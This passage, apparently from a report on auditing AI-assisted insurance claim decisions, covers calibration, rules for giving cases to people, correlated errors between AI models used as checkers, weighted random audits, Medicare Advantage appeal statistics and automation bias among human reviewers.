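A more accurate model can also make more errors that reviewers never see. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. But Carbon guessed on 11% of the remaining 42%, so 4.6% of all its answers were confident errors, compared with about 2.1% for Argon. An insurer that switched from Argon to Carbon and kept its escalation rule would get more decisions right, but about twice as many errors would bypass its reviewers. Insurers should therefore retest the rule whenever they change models.

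Insurers can correct a model's reported confidence by grouping past claims by that confidence and counting how often the model was right in each group. If the model was right on 80% of the claims where it reported 95% confidence, the insurer treats 95% as 80%. This is called calibration, and it requires a sample of claims for which people have established the right answer.

### Deciding what to automate

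Calibrated confidence still doesn't tell an insurer where to set the threshold. Sending a doubtful claim to a person only helps if the person is more likely to get it right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, turn this comparison into a rule for yes-or-no decisions. If a calibrated AI puts the probability of "yes" at *x*, following it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing *x*. The rule is to automate when

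max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

and otherwise to give the case to a person and show them *x*. (Showing it is best if *V* curves upwards, as it did in their data.)

The economists call *V* a sufficient statistic because a designer who knows it doesn't need to know why people make mistakes. Laziness, overconfidence and distrust of the AI affect the outcome only through *V*. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system words it or which other cases it sends them.

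To measure *V*, the economists paid 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true, and could search the web. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. The rule therefore automates those cases and sends the rest to people.

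In a second experiment with new participants, people who judged every statement were right 68.9% of the time without AI and 72.3% with it. GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Accuracy was 74.9% when the cases where the AI was confident were automated and people judged the rest with the AI's probability in view. It was 74.7% when the probability was hidden, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases well. The economists had used the first experiment to predict the accuracy of all five policies they tested, and each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points.

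People did worse than the AI mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Correcting that overconfidence would have added 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. Earlier research by Agarwal and other colleagues found the opposite in radiologists, who judged their own skill well but gave the AI too little weight. An insurer would therefore have to measure *V* for its own staff, who can also phone a hospital or ask for a missing invoice.

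The rule allows a lot of error. It leaves a case at 70% to the machine, which will be wrong on three in ten such cases, because the participants would have done no better. The basic version treats all mistakes as equally bad. An insurer that considers a wrongful denial of surgery worse than an overpaid vet bill can build that into the objective, which would move the thresholds.

Better AI leaves less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and letting it search the web. The share of statements that the rule gives to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and people's contribution to accuracy from 2.3 points to 0.4. This estimate uses the old measurements of *V*, without new human participants.

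### When one AI checks another

If people can review only a few decisions, an insurer might have a second AI review all of them and treat agreement between the two as a sign that a decision is right. But two models can make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how often this happens. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they are both wrong on a share

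*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

of cases. When the only possible answers are approve and deny, two models that are both wrong also agree.

Suppose the deciding AI is wrong on 5% of claims and the checker on 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of claims, and the checker would disagree with 45,000 of the insurer's 50,000 errors. If the checker shared all of the decider's errors, it would catch none. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the written answers of different models. At that level, both models are wrong on 2.1% of claims, and the checker agrees with about 21,300 errors, more than four times the 5,000 it would miss if errors were independent. Their tests covered 15 openly available models judging statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", so the correlation on insurance claims could be quite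 different.

Buying the checker from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues also judged statements from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the same activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

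*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found, across more than 350 models, that more accurate models also tend to share more of their errors, even when different companies make them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers.

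Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. An insurer that uses a stronger model to check a cheap deciding model should therefore expect the measured error rate to be lower than the true one.

The insurer can find some shared errors without human review by asking each model whether the policy covers a loss and, separately, whether the policy excludes it. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong on one of them, and if both models do this on the same claim, they share an error. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. The remaining errors were consistent, as when both models answer that a covered loss is excluded and not covered. Only a person with the policy,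 or another independent source, can catch those errors, so human audits have to include claims on which the models agree.

### Keeping part of the audit random

Targeted reviews find more errors but reveal little about errors elsewhere. In the insurer's high-risk group of 100,000 decisions, 23,000 are wrong. Only 3% of the other 900,000 are wrong, but that is 27,000 errors, more than half the total. If the insurer audits only the high-risk group, it learns nothing about those 27,000 errors.

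The problem gets worse if the insurer retrains its risk score on the errors its reviewers find. Those errors all come from claims that the old score ranked high, so the new score will tend to rank the same kinds of claims high. Suppose that after a software update, the AI starts misreading invoices from a chain of vets whose claims have always scored low. Reviewers don't open those files, so none of the new errors enter the training data and the scores stay low. Meanwhile, reviewers keep finding errors in the usual places, so the score appears to work. Chohlas-Wood avoided this problem by training the SNAP risk model on randomly sampled households.

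The remedy is to give every decision some chance of an audit and record that chance. If decision *i* had a probability *π*ᵢ of selection, an error found there counts as 1/*π*ᵢ errors. The estimated error rate is the sum of these counts divided by the total number of decisions.

Suppose the insurer audits a random 10,000 decisions from each group, and the auditors recognise every error they see.

| Group | Decisions | Chance of audit | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
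|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 2,300 | 10 | 23,000 |
| All others | 900,000 | 1 in 90 | 300 | 90 | 27,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 2,600 | | 50,000 |

The weighted estimate is 5%, which is correct. Without weights it would be 13%. The auditors find 2.6 times as many errors as they would in a simple random audit, and the margin of error hardly changes (0.31 percentage points instead of 0.30). They correct 2,000 fewer errors than they would by auditing only high-risk claims.

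With two groups, this is the same arithmetic as stratified sampling, but the method also works when each claim has its own chance of selection that rises smoothly with its risk score. The insurer can also use these weights to correct the training data when it updates the score, so that the 300 errors from ordinary claims count as 27,000.

Every decision must have some chance of being audited, because weighting can't account for claims that could never be picked. Very small chances also make the estimated error rate unstable. If the insurer audited only 100 of the 900,000 ordinary decisions, it would expect to find three errors, and each would count as 9,000. Finding one more or one fewer would move the estimated overall error rate by 0.9 percentage points.

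### Combining many AI verdicts with a few human ones

An AI checker can read all million decisions, while people can read 20,000. The checker's count of errors is precise but probably wrong, and the human count is less precise but, if the auditors are good, correct on average. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It takes the checker's error rate across all decisions and adds a correction that people measure in a random sample:

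*p* ≈ checker's rate on all decisions + (human rate − checker's rate) in the sample

Suppose the checker marks 60,000 of one million decisions as wrong, or 6%. Auditors examine a random 20,000 without seeing its verdicts and find 1,000 errors. The checker had marked 800 of these and missed 200, but it had also marked 400 correct decisions as wrong. Its count for the sample was 1,200 errors instead of 1,000, which overstates the error rate by one percentage point. Subtracting that point from 6% gives an estimated error rate of 5% for all the decisions.

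The combined estimate has a margin of error of 0.24 points. Auditors would need about 32,000 audits to match it without the checker, so this mediocre checker adds as much precision as 12,000 extra audits. If the checker missed only 100 errors in the sample and wrongly marked only 100 correct decisions, the margin would shrink to 0.14 points, which would otherwise take 95,000 audits. But if its results differed from the auditors' on more than about 5% of decisions, the combined estimate would be less precise than the human audit alone. Refined versions of the method avoid this by giving a weak checker less weight.

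The method also works when the checker makes the same errors as the deciding AI. Auditors find such errors in the random sample, and the correction includes them. The estimate becomes less precise but stays centred on the right value. Kim and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison with correct answers for every pair of model and grader.

However, the formula doesn't correct the auditors' mistakes. Yin, Su and Li (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that methods for choosing which cases people should label usually assume that people give each case their full effort. The auditors in the running example catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions. With their verdicts, prediction-powered inference would converge on an error rate of 3.95% instead of 5%, and a better checker would only narrow the margin of error around 3.95%.

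## Appeals and complaints as a source of corrections

Claimants can often spot errors that an auditor rereading the file would miss. If the insurer tells Laura that there was no storm, she knows the decision is wrong because the storm cut off her power. If she appeals, she is in effect auditing that one decision without pay.

### Who appeals

An appeal corrects a wrong denial only if the claimant realises that it is wrong, contests it and wins. Suppose half of wrongly denied claimants realise it, 30% of those appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed. Appeals then correct 12% of the wrong denials. Even if every appeal succeeded, the figure would rise only to 15%.

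Whether claimants notice an error depends partly on what the insurer tells them. Laura can dispute a denial if the reason given is "no severe weather at your address", but "policy conditions not met" gives her little to check. Underpayments are harder to spot than wrongful denials. If the software paid her AUD 180 instead of AUD 250, she might assume the policy covered only part of the food.

Appealing also has to be worth the time. If an appeal takes Laura three hours and she has an even chance of winning AUD 250, she can expect to earn about AUD 42 an hour. For a claim of AUD 60, she can expect AUD 10 an hour, and many people wouldn't appeal for that. Wrong denials are therefore more likely to stand when the claim is small or the claimant is too ill or busy to appeal.

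In health care, a doctor or hospital may appeal on the patient's behalf. They have the medical records, know the insurer's rules better than most patients do, and usually earn money if the treatment goes ahead.

### The range of possible error rates

The best public figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who would otherwise be in traditional Medicare. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per person, so they keep more money when they pay for less care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, analyses the data these insurers must report. The figures combine decisions by people and by software.

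Insurers made 52.8 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024 and denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, or about 470,000, and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. The insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000, and upheld the other 90,000 or so.

It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of denials were wrong, but the figures don't support that. Let *s* be the share of denials that people appeal and *o* the overturn rate. If every overturned denial was an error and every upheld one was right, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between

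*s* × *o* and 1 − *s* × (1 − *o*)

The lower limit applies if every denial that nobody appealed was right, and the upper limit applies if every one was wrong. For 2024 the limits are 9.3% and 97.8%. The gap between them is 1 − *s*, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so more accurate appeal decisions would not narrow it.

The next table shows how very different error rates can produce the same appeal figures. Out of 1,000 denials, people appeal 115, and the insurer overturns 93 and upholds 22. The table assumes the insurer decides every appeal correctly.

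| Share of denials that are wrong | Wrong denials that people appeal | Right denials that people appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93 of 100 (93%) | 22 of 900 (2.4%) |
| 50% | 93 of 500 (19%) | 22 of 500 (4.4%) |
| 81% | 93 of 810 (11.5%) | 22 of 190 (11.6%) |
| 95% | 93 of 950 (9.8%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |

In the first row, people are very good at recognising wrong denials. In the third, they appeal right and wrong denials equally often, which is the only case where the overturn rate matches the error rate. The last row looks implausible because it requires people with a bad case to appeal far more often than people with a good one. If wrongly denied patients are at least as likely to appeal as rightly denied ones, the upper limit falls from 98% to 81%. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, since the patients who most need the care may be the least able to appeal.

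### Why a reversal may not mean an error

The lower limit of 9.3% is also uncertain, because an insurer can reverse a denial that was correct when made. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked required documents, as the dog owner's claim lacked its invoice. If only half of the overturned denials were errors, the lower limit would drop to 4.6%.

The overturn rate also counts partial reversals the same as full ones. Suppose an insurer approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions, and an appeal adds two more. The insurer was wrong about only two of the four sessions it denied, but the case counts as overturned. Insurers may also concede appeals over cheap treatments because a dispute would cost more than the treatment.

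People probably also choose their stronger cases to appeal, which would push the overturn rate above the error rate. Traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for only a few services, offers weak evidence of this. In 2022, people appealed just 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while for non-emergency ambulance transport they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. Two other cases don't fit this pattern. People appealed 6.6% of traditional Medicare's denials for hospital outpatient services in 2022 and won only 22.2% of those appeals. In 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest overturn rate (51.0%) of the large Medicare Advantage insurers.

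### Comparing overturn rates

A federal rule now makes insurers in several programmes publish their overturn rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first figures, which cover 2025. The largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal Affordable Care Act Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance.

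The Medicare Advantage rates for 2024 (80.7%) and 2025 (67%) measure different things, so the apparent drop can't be taken at face value. The 2024 figure covers only appeals to the insurer. For the 2025 figure, insurers are supposed to include every level of appeal, internal and external, although the government seems to have clarified this only in early 2026. The 2025 figure also excludes urgent requests and smaller insurers.

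KFF also had to average the insurers' rates differently for 2025. The 2024 rate divides all overturned denials by all appeals, so insurers with more appeals have more influence. For 2025, insurers had to publish only percentages, so KFF weighted these by enrolment. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members, and one overturns 90% of 9,000 appeals while the other overturns 40% of 1,000. From the same data, the first method gives 85% and the second 65%. Real insurers' rates can differ this much. In 2025, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials and Kaiser overturned 40%.

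The rate may be higher in Medicare Advantage partly because an independent reviewer automatically gets every case in which the insurer upholds its own denial. The other two markets have no automatic external medical review. According to KFF, the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has suggested that this may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to look harder at the first appeal. If insurers drop weak denials because they expect an outside review, a high overturn rate could partly be a sign of a good appeals process.

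The figures can't show how large this effect is, because the markets cover different patients and treatments, and insurers within the same market also differ widely. In Medicaid managed care, which has no automatic review, UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed denials, while the other large insurers overturned between 22% and 48%.

### An audit of denials

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined denials by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, whether or not anyone had appealed them. It drew a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials and 250 payment denials from the first week of June 2019. Removing ineligible cases left 430.

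Coding experts checked each case against the rules the insurer had cited. Physicians also read the medical records in 162 cases where the answer depended on whether the patient needed the care. The Inspector General estimated that 13% of prior authorisation denials met Medicare's coverage rules, and that 18% of payment denials met both those rules and the insurer's billing rules.

Insurers often denied prior authorisation by applying clinical criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain. One refused an MRI for a patient whose hand still hurt five months after a fall, because the patient had not had an X-ray first. Others asked for documents that were already in the file. Most of the incorrect denials of payment came from employees' mistakes or badly programmed software.

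America's Health Insurance Plans, the industry's trade association, called the sample "extraordinarily small", according to a legal commentary that Pandya co-wrote. The sample contained 247 prior authorisation requests, and the Inspector General had concerns about 33 of them. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about four percentage points for a sample that size. The estimate is therefore imprecise, but if wrong denials were rare, chance alone could hardly explain it. The age of the data is a bigger problem, because one week in 2019 is a poor guide to how insurers' systems perform now.

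The 13% could be too high because the government's guidance at the time did not make clear which extra clinical criteria insurers could use, so some of these denials may have been allowed. It could also be too low, because the procedure was better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors. When the first physician thought the care was necessary, a panel of three had to agree, but when the first physician sided with the insurer, the panel met only if that physician wanted to consult colleagues.

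The audit also shows how few wrong denials insurers corrected. Of the prior authorisation requests that insurers denied, 13% met Medicare's rules, but insurers reversed less than a quarter of those denials (3% of the total) within three months. Of the payment requests they denied, 18% met the rules, and they reversed a third of those denials (6% of the total) in the same period. Insurers reversed every wrong prior authorisation denial in the sample that someone appealed, but even a successful appeal can't undo a delay. One patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a CT scan that the original request had justified.

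Data from the same year suggest that many overturned denials were not errors, given what was in the file. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019 and won more than 80% of the time, so insurers overturned at least 6% of all denials. That is twice the Inspector General's 3%. New documents may explain much of the difference, but some reversals may have taken longer than three months, and the 3% is based on only a handful of cases.

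Appeal figures can also miss corrections. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned about 259,000 payment denials on appeal, or 0.5% of the 56.2 million they issued. The 6% that the Inspector General found a year later is much higher, probably because doctors and hospitals under contract with an insurer use a separate dispute process. An insurer that wants to learn from its mistakes should therefore record disputes and informal complaints as well as appeals.

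An audit can reveal errors that an insurer has missed. In one case, an insurer's software picked the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider, so the provider appeared to have no contract with the insurer. The insurer noticed only when the Inspector General asked for the file. It then paid the $108 payment request and reported that the same fault might have affected 163 others.

The Inspector General returned to denials in June 2026. The American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* relates that insurers had overturned 95% of the appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities. This is another overturn rate, so it has the same weakness as the 80.7%, and the Inspector General's report itself "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". (The fraction that people appeal could be very small. Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth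 over nH Predict, software that estimates how long patients need care after a hospital stay, allege that hardly anyone does.)

An insurer could settle the matter for its own denials with a modest audit of those that nobody appealed. Suppose its appeal figures match the 2024 averages, every overturned denial was an error, and every upheld one was right. It audits a random 1,000 of the other denials and finds that 50 were wrong, or 5%. Its estimate for all denials is then

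11.5% × 80.7% + 88.5% × 5% ≈ 13.7%

with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. Without the audit, the possible range was 88.5 points wide.

### Approvals that nobody contests

Appeals reveal even less about wrongful approvals. In an earlier example, an insurer wrongly approved 4,750 claims and wrongly denied 5,250. If every customer with a wrong denial appealed and won, the 4,750 wrong approvals would remain, apart from any that paid the customer too little. An insurer that tuned its software to reduce successful appeals could end up with more wrong approvals, because the easiest way to reduce those appeals is to approve more claims.

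An overpayment may go unreported because the recipient has no reason to complain and the person who loses the money may never find out. This is a particular risk for American employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer to process the claims. When the insurer approves a false bill, the employer pays the doctor or hospital, and the patient may notice nothing.

In October 2026, six such employers sued UnitedHealth: Kraft Heinz, Whirlpool, Ralph Lauren, W.W. Grainger, Aramark and Sterling Jewelers. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports their allegation that the insurer routinely used their health plans' money to pay false, fraudulent and inflated claims while collecting undisclosed fees. The lawsuit is new, and no court has made findings on these allegations. If the allegations are true, the employers had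 to discover the errors themselves, because an ordinary appeal would never have revealed them.

Kraft Heinz had made a similar accusation against another insurer, Aetna, in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Kraft Panel Sues Aetna for Health Plan Missteps, Claims Data* describes the company's allegation that Aetna automatically approved improper claims, including thousands of duplicates, without human review. Kraft Heinz said it had asked for its claims data in 2021 and received only an incomplete set that Aetna had selected.

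An employer can't estimate an error rate from records the insurer picked, or from appeals alone, because neither is a random sample. With the full payment records, the employer could draw its own random sample and ask for the medical files behind those payments. It could also search the records for payments with the same patient, date and treatment, which would expose many duplicates without anyone opening a medical file.

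## Automation bias: why reviewers accept wrong decisions

Random audits, risk scores and appeals all depend on a reviewer noticing that a decision is wrong. The running example assumes that reviewers catch 60% of the wrong decisions they review. When they miss one, the insurer needs to know why, because a reviewer who never opened the file needs a different remedy from one who read it and agreed with the AI.

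### What the term covers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. Suppose an employee reviews the denial of Laura's food-spoilage claim, sees on the screen that the weather record covers the wrong suburb, and approves the denial anyway because the system is usually right.

An employee who signs without opening the weather record is complacent. Cigna's doctors reportedly did something similar with batches of denials. Complacency overlaps with automation bias because the evidence was available even if the employee didn't read it, and researchers don't always separate the two. But a clearer screen, which might help an employee who reads it, won't help one who isn't looking at it.

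Deskilling is a loss of ability. After three years of confirming AI decisions, a claims handler may no longer know how to match a loss to a policy exclusion. Hiding the AI's answer would not help a handler who has lost this skill, though it would help one who still has it but defers too readily to the AI.

Trust can also be justified. If a system is right on 99% of small food claims, an employee who accepts a claim for AUD 60 after a quick look has made a sensible choice, even if the system was wrong about that claim. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, where people reject good advice because an algorithm produced it.

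A reviewer can also check properly and still accept a wrong decision. For example, a caseworker might consult every required record and then approve housing support for a tenant with an undeclared job. This error is not automation bias, because no available evidence contradicted the payment.

A mistake is harder to classify when a nurse reads a patient's notes carefully, misjudges them just as the AI did, and upholds a wrongful denial. The notes contained evidence against the AI's decision, but whether the AI caused the mistake depends on what the nurse would have decided without seeing its answer, and a single file can't show that. Experimenters can estimate the AI's average effect on a group by showing its answer to some people and not to others. Without that comparison, a low detection rate doesn't prove automation bias, because the errors may simply be hard to spot.

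*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises older research on automation, which distinguishes two kinds of error caused by the bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an employee signs Laura's denial. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system didn't flag, such as a forged invoice that the fraud agent let through. Most of the experiments below measure errors of commission, so they provide little evidence of how often staff make errors of omission.

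### What wrong advice does to professional decisions

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people with food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestions, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The table covers the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion.

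| Difficulty | Correct answers without a suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Wrong suggestions increased errors most on easy questions, though there were only four of these. Across all 35 questions, caseworkers without a chatbot got 62% wrong, and wrong suggestions raised this to 81.5%. So about three quarters of the wrong answers given after wrong suggestions would probably have happened anyway because the caseworkers didn't know the rule.

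The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy also had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04), and the caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. They had been asked not to look anything up and typically spent 37 seconds on a question, so a claims reviewer with the policy open should do better.

Doctors are vulnerable to automation bias too, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. Statistical adjustment widened the gap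 from 11.6 to 14 points.

If the flawed advice did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the affected cases was about 28 points. The loss may have been larger among participants who read the wrong advice, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison. Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy below its level without AI.

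Experience partly protects reviewers from automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

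In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested people who knew the AI could be wrong and had already formed their own opinions. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, recorded how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to count.

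The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. If claims reviewers behave the same way, they will be more likely to miss an underpayment than an outright denial.

Even when the experts recognised a problem, they often kept their own score. They revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Keeping their own score was often the right response to a bad AI score in this experiment. But in claims handling, the AI's decision usually stands unless a reviewer changes it, so a reviewer who has doubts and does nothing leaves the error in place.

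### Why reviewers go along

Reviewers who see a proposed answer tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The answer doesn't seem to need to come from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the medical advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. An insurer that replaced the AI's summary with a junior colleague's recommendation might have much the same problem.

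Agreeing with a summary also takes far less work than working through the file from scratch. Even without AI, reviewers under time pressure can miss serious defects. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff check requests for default judgments, which let a creditor win because the debtor never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical file has 55 pages and that staff attorneys spend about four minutes on it. Research assistants who applied a detailed checklist needed 14 minutes. In a random sample of 92 requests, they found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the six on those grounds.

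The auditors in the running example correct about three errors per 100 decisions. Each decision takes twenty minutes to review, so they work about 11 hours for each correction. A reviewer who has found nothing all day may start to skim.

Skimming can be a rational choice for the reviewer, as Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show with a mathematical model. In slightly simplified form, a worker who has left a task to the AI chooses the amount of checking effort *s* that maximises

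*p* × *φ*(*s*) × *G* − *C*(*s*)

Here *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *φ*(*s*) the chance that effort *s* reveals the error, *G* the worker's net gain from fixing it, and *C*(*s*) the cost of the effort. If every possible check costs the worker more than the expected gain, the worker does best by not checking. The insurer may lose far more from an error than the worker does, so it may want a check that the worker has good reason to skip.

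Small obstacles on the screen add to *C*(*s*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. A claims system creates the same problem if one click accepts a denial but reversing it requires three forms.

Quotas make this worse if they count finished files, because agreeing is the quickest way to finish one. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) write that heavy caseloads make benefit decisions less accurate and consistent, and that the outcome may depend more on who decides than on the facts. It is less clear that time pressure increases automation bias itself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found the bias in about 7% of cases, and no more often under time pressure. With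 so few instances of the bias, the experiment could easily have missed an increase, and there were signs that time pressure made the pathologists follow wrong advice more closely.

Some agencies also require staff to explain an override but not an approval. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that recommends whether someone is eligible for benefits. A participant from a civil society organisation worried that caseworkers might accept Avola's recommendations because they were short of time and would have to justify any deviation in a report that quality assurance staff would check. The study did not measure how often this happened.

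Rules like these can make automation bias look more common than it is. Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, and staff accepted its choice more than 99% of the time. But HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, points out that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. Some staff may have disagreed with the algorithm but decided an override wasn't worth the trouble.

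Reviewers may also feel less responsible for a mistake if a machine recommended it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a mistake when they have followed the algorithm.

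Fear of blame may lead people to act against the aims of a system's designers. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment with 86 caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. For about half of 3,183 job seekers, the caseworkers saw an algorithm's prediction of how long the person would stay unemployed. The canton wanted them to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, they held more early meetings with people who were expected to find work quickly. Arni and Körtner suggest they did this because a caseworker looks bad when someone expected to find work quickly stays unemployed.

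Reviewers may also put their employer's interests first. The European Commission tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they followed a discriminatory AI as often as one programmed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If reviewers know that their insurer wants fewer payouts, showing them better evidence may not persuade them to reverse a denial.

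### Reviewers who override too much

Telling staff to trust the AI less can make their decisions worse. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both participants from the US Military Academy and members of the general public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges in the study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

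Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

Pride may be part of why people reject AI advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), when the experiment made participants more concerned about their image, they followed AI advice 4.5 percentage points less often and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, but the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time, by the paper's rough estimate.

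Gosciak and colleagues' caseworkers made both kinds of mistake. On the 35 questions in the table, they answered 18.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong and 27% incorrectly when it was right. Reviewers with those rates would make decisions less accurate whenever the AI was right more than about 41% of the time. The questions were unusually hard, but a reviewer who doesn't know the rules well can introduce more errors than they correct.

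False corrections matter so much because 19,000 of the 20,000 audited decisions in the running example are right. If a new warning raised the detection rate from 60% to 70%, auditors would correct another 100 errors. But if it also raised the false-correction rate from 1% to 2%, they would change another 190 right decisions to wrong ones. Unless missed errors do more harm than false corrections, the detection rate has to rise by at least 19 percentage points for each point added to the false-correction rate.

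In Dong and colleagues' study, experts disagreed with 44% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If auditors with those rates reviewed 1,000 wrong decisions and 19,000 right ones, and changed every decision they disagreed with, they would correct 440 errors and make 1,900 right decisions wrong. When a reviewer disagrees with a decision, an insurer should therefore check it more closely before changing it.

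An average override rate can also hide unequal treatment. Human-AI Coevolution, a research bibliography, summarises a public-sector study in which people overrode an algorithm when evidence contradicted it, but followed its advice selectively, when it matched ethnic stereotypes. Claims reviewers who did the same might correct errors for some groups of claimants and accept similar errors for others.

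### Changing the task and the screen

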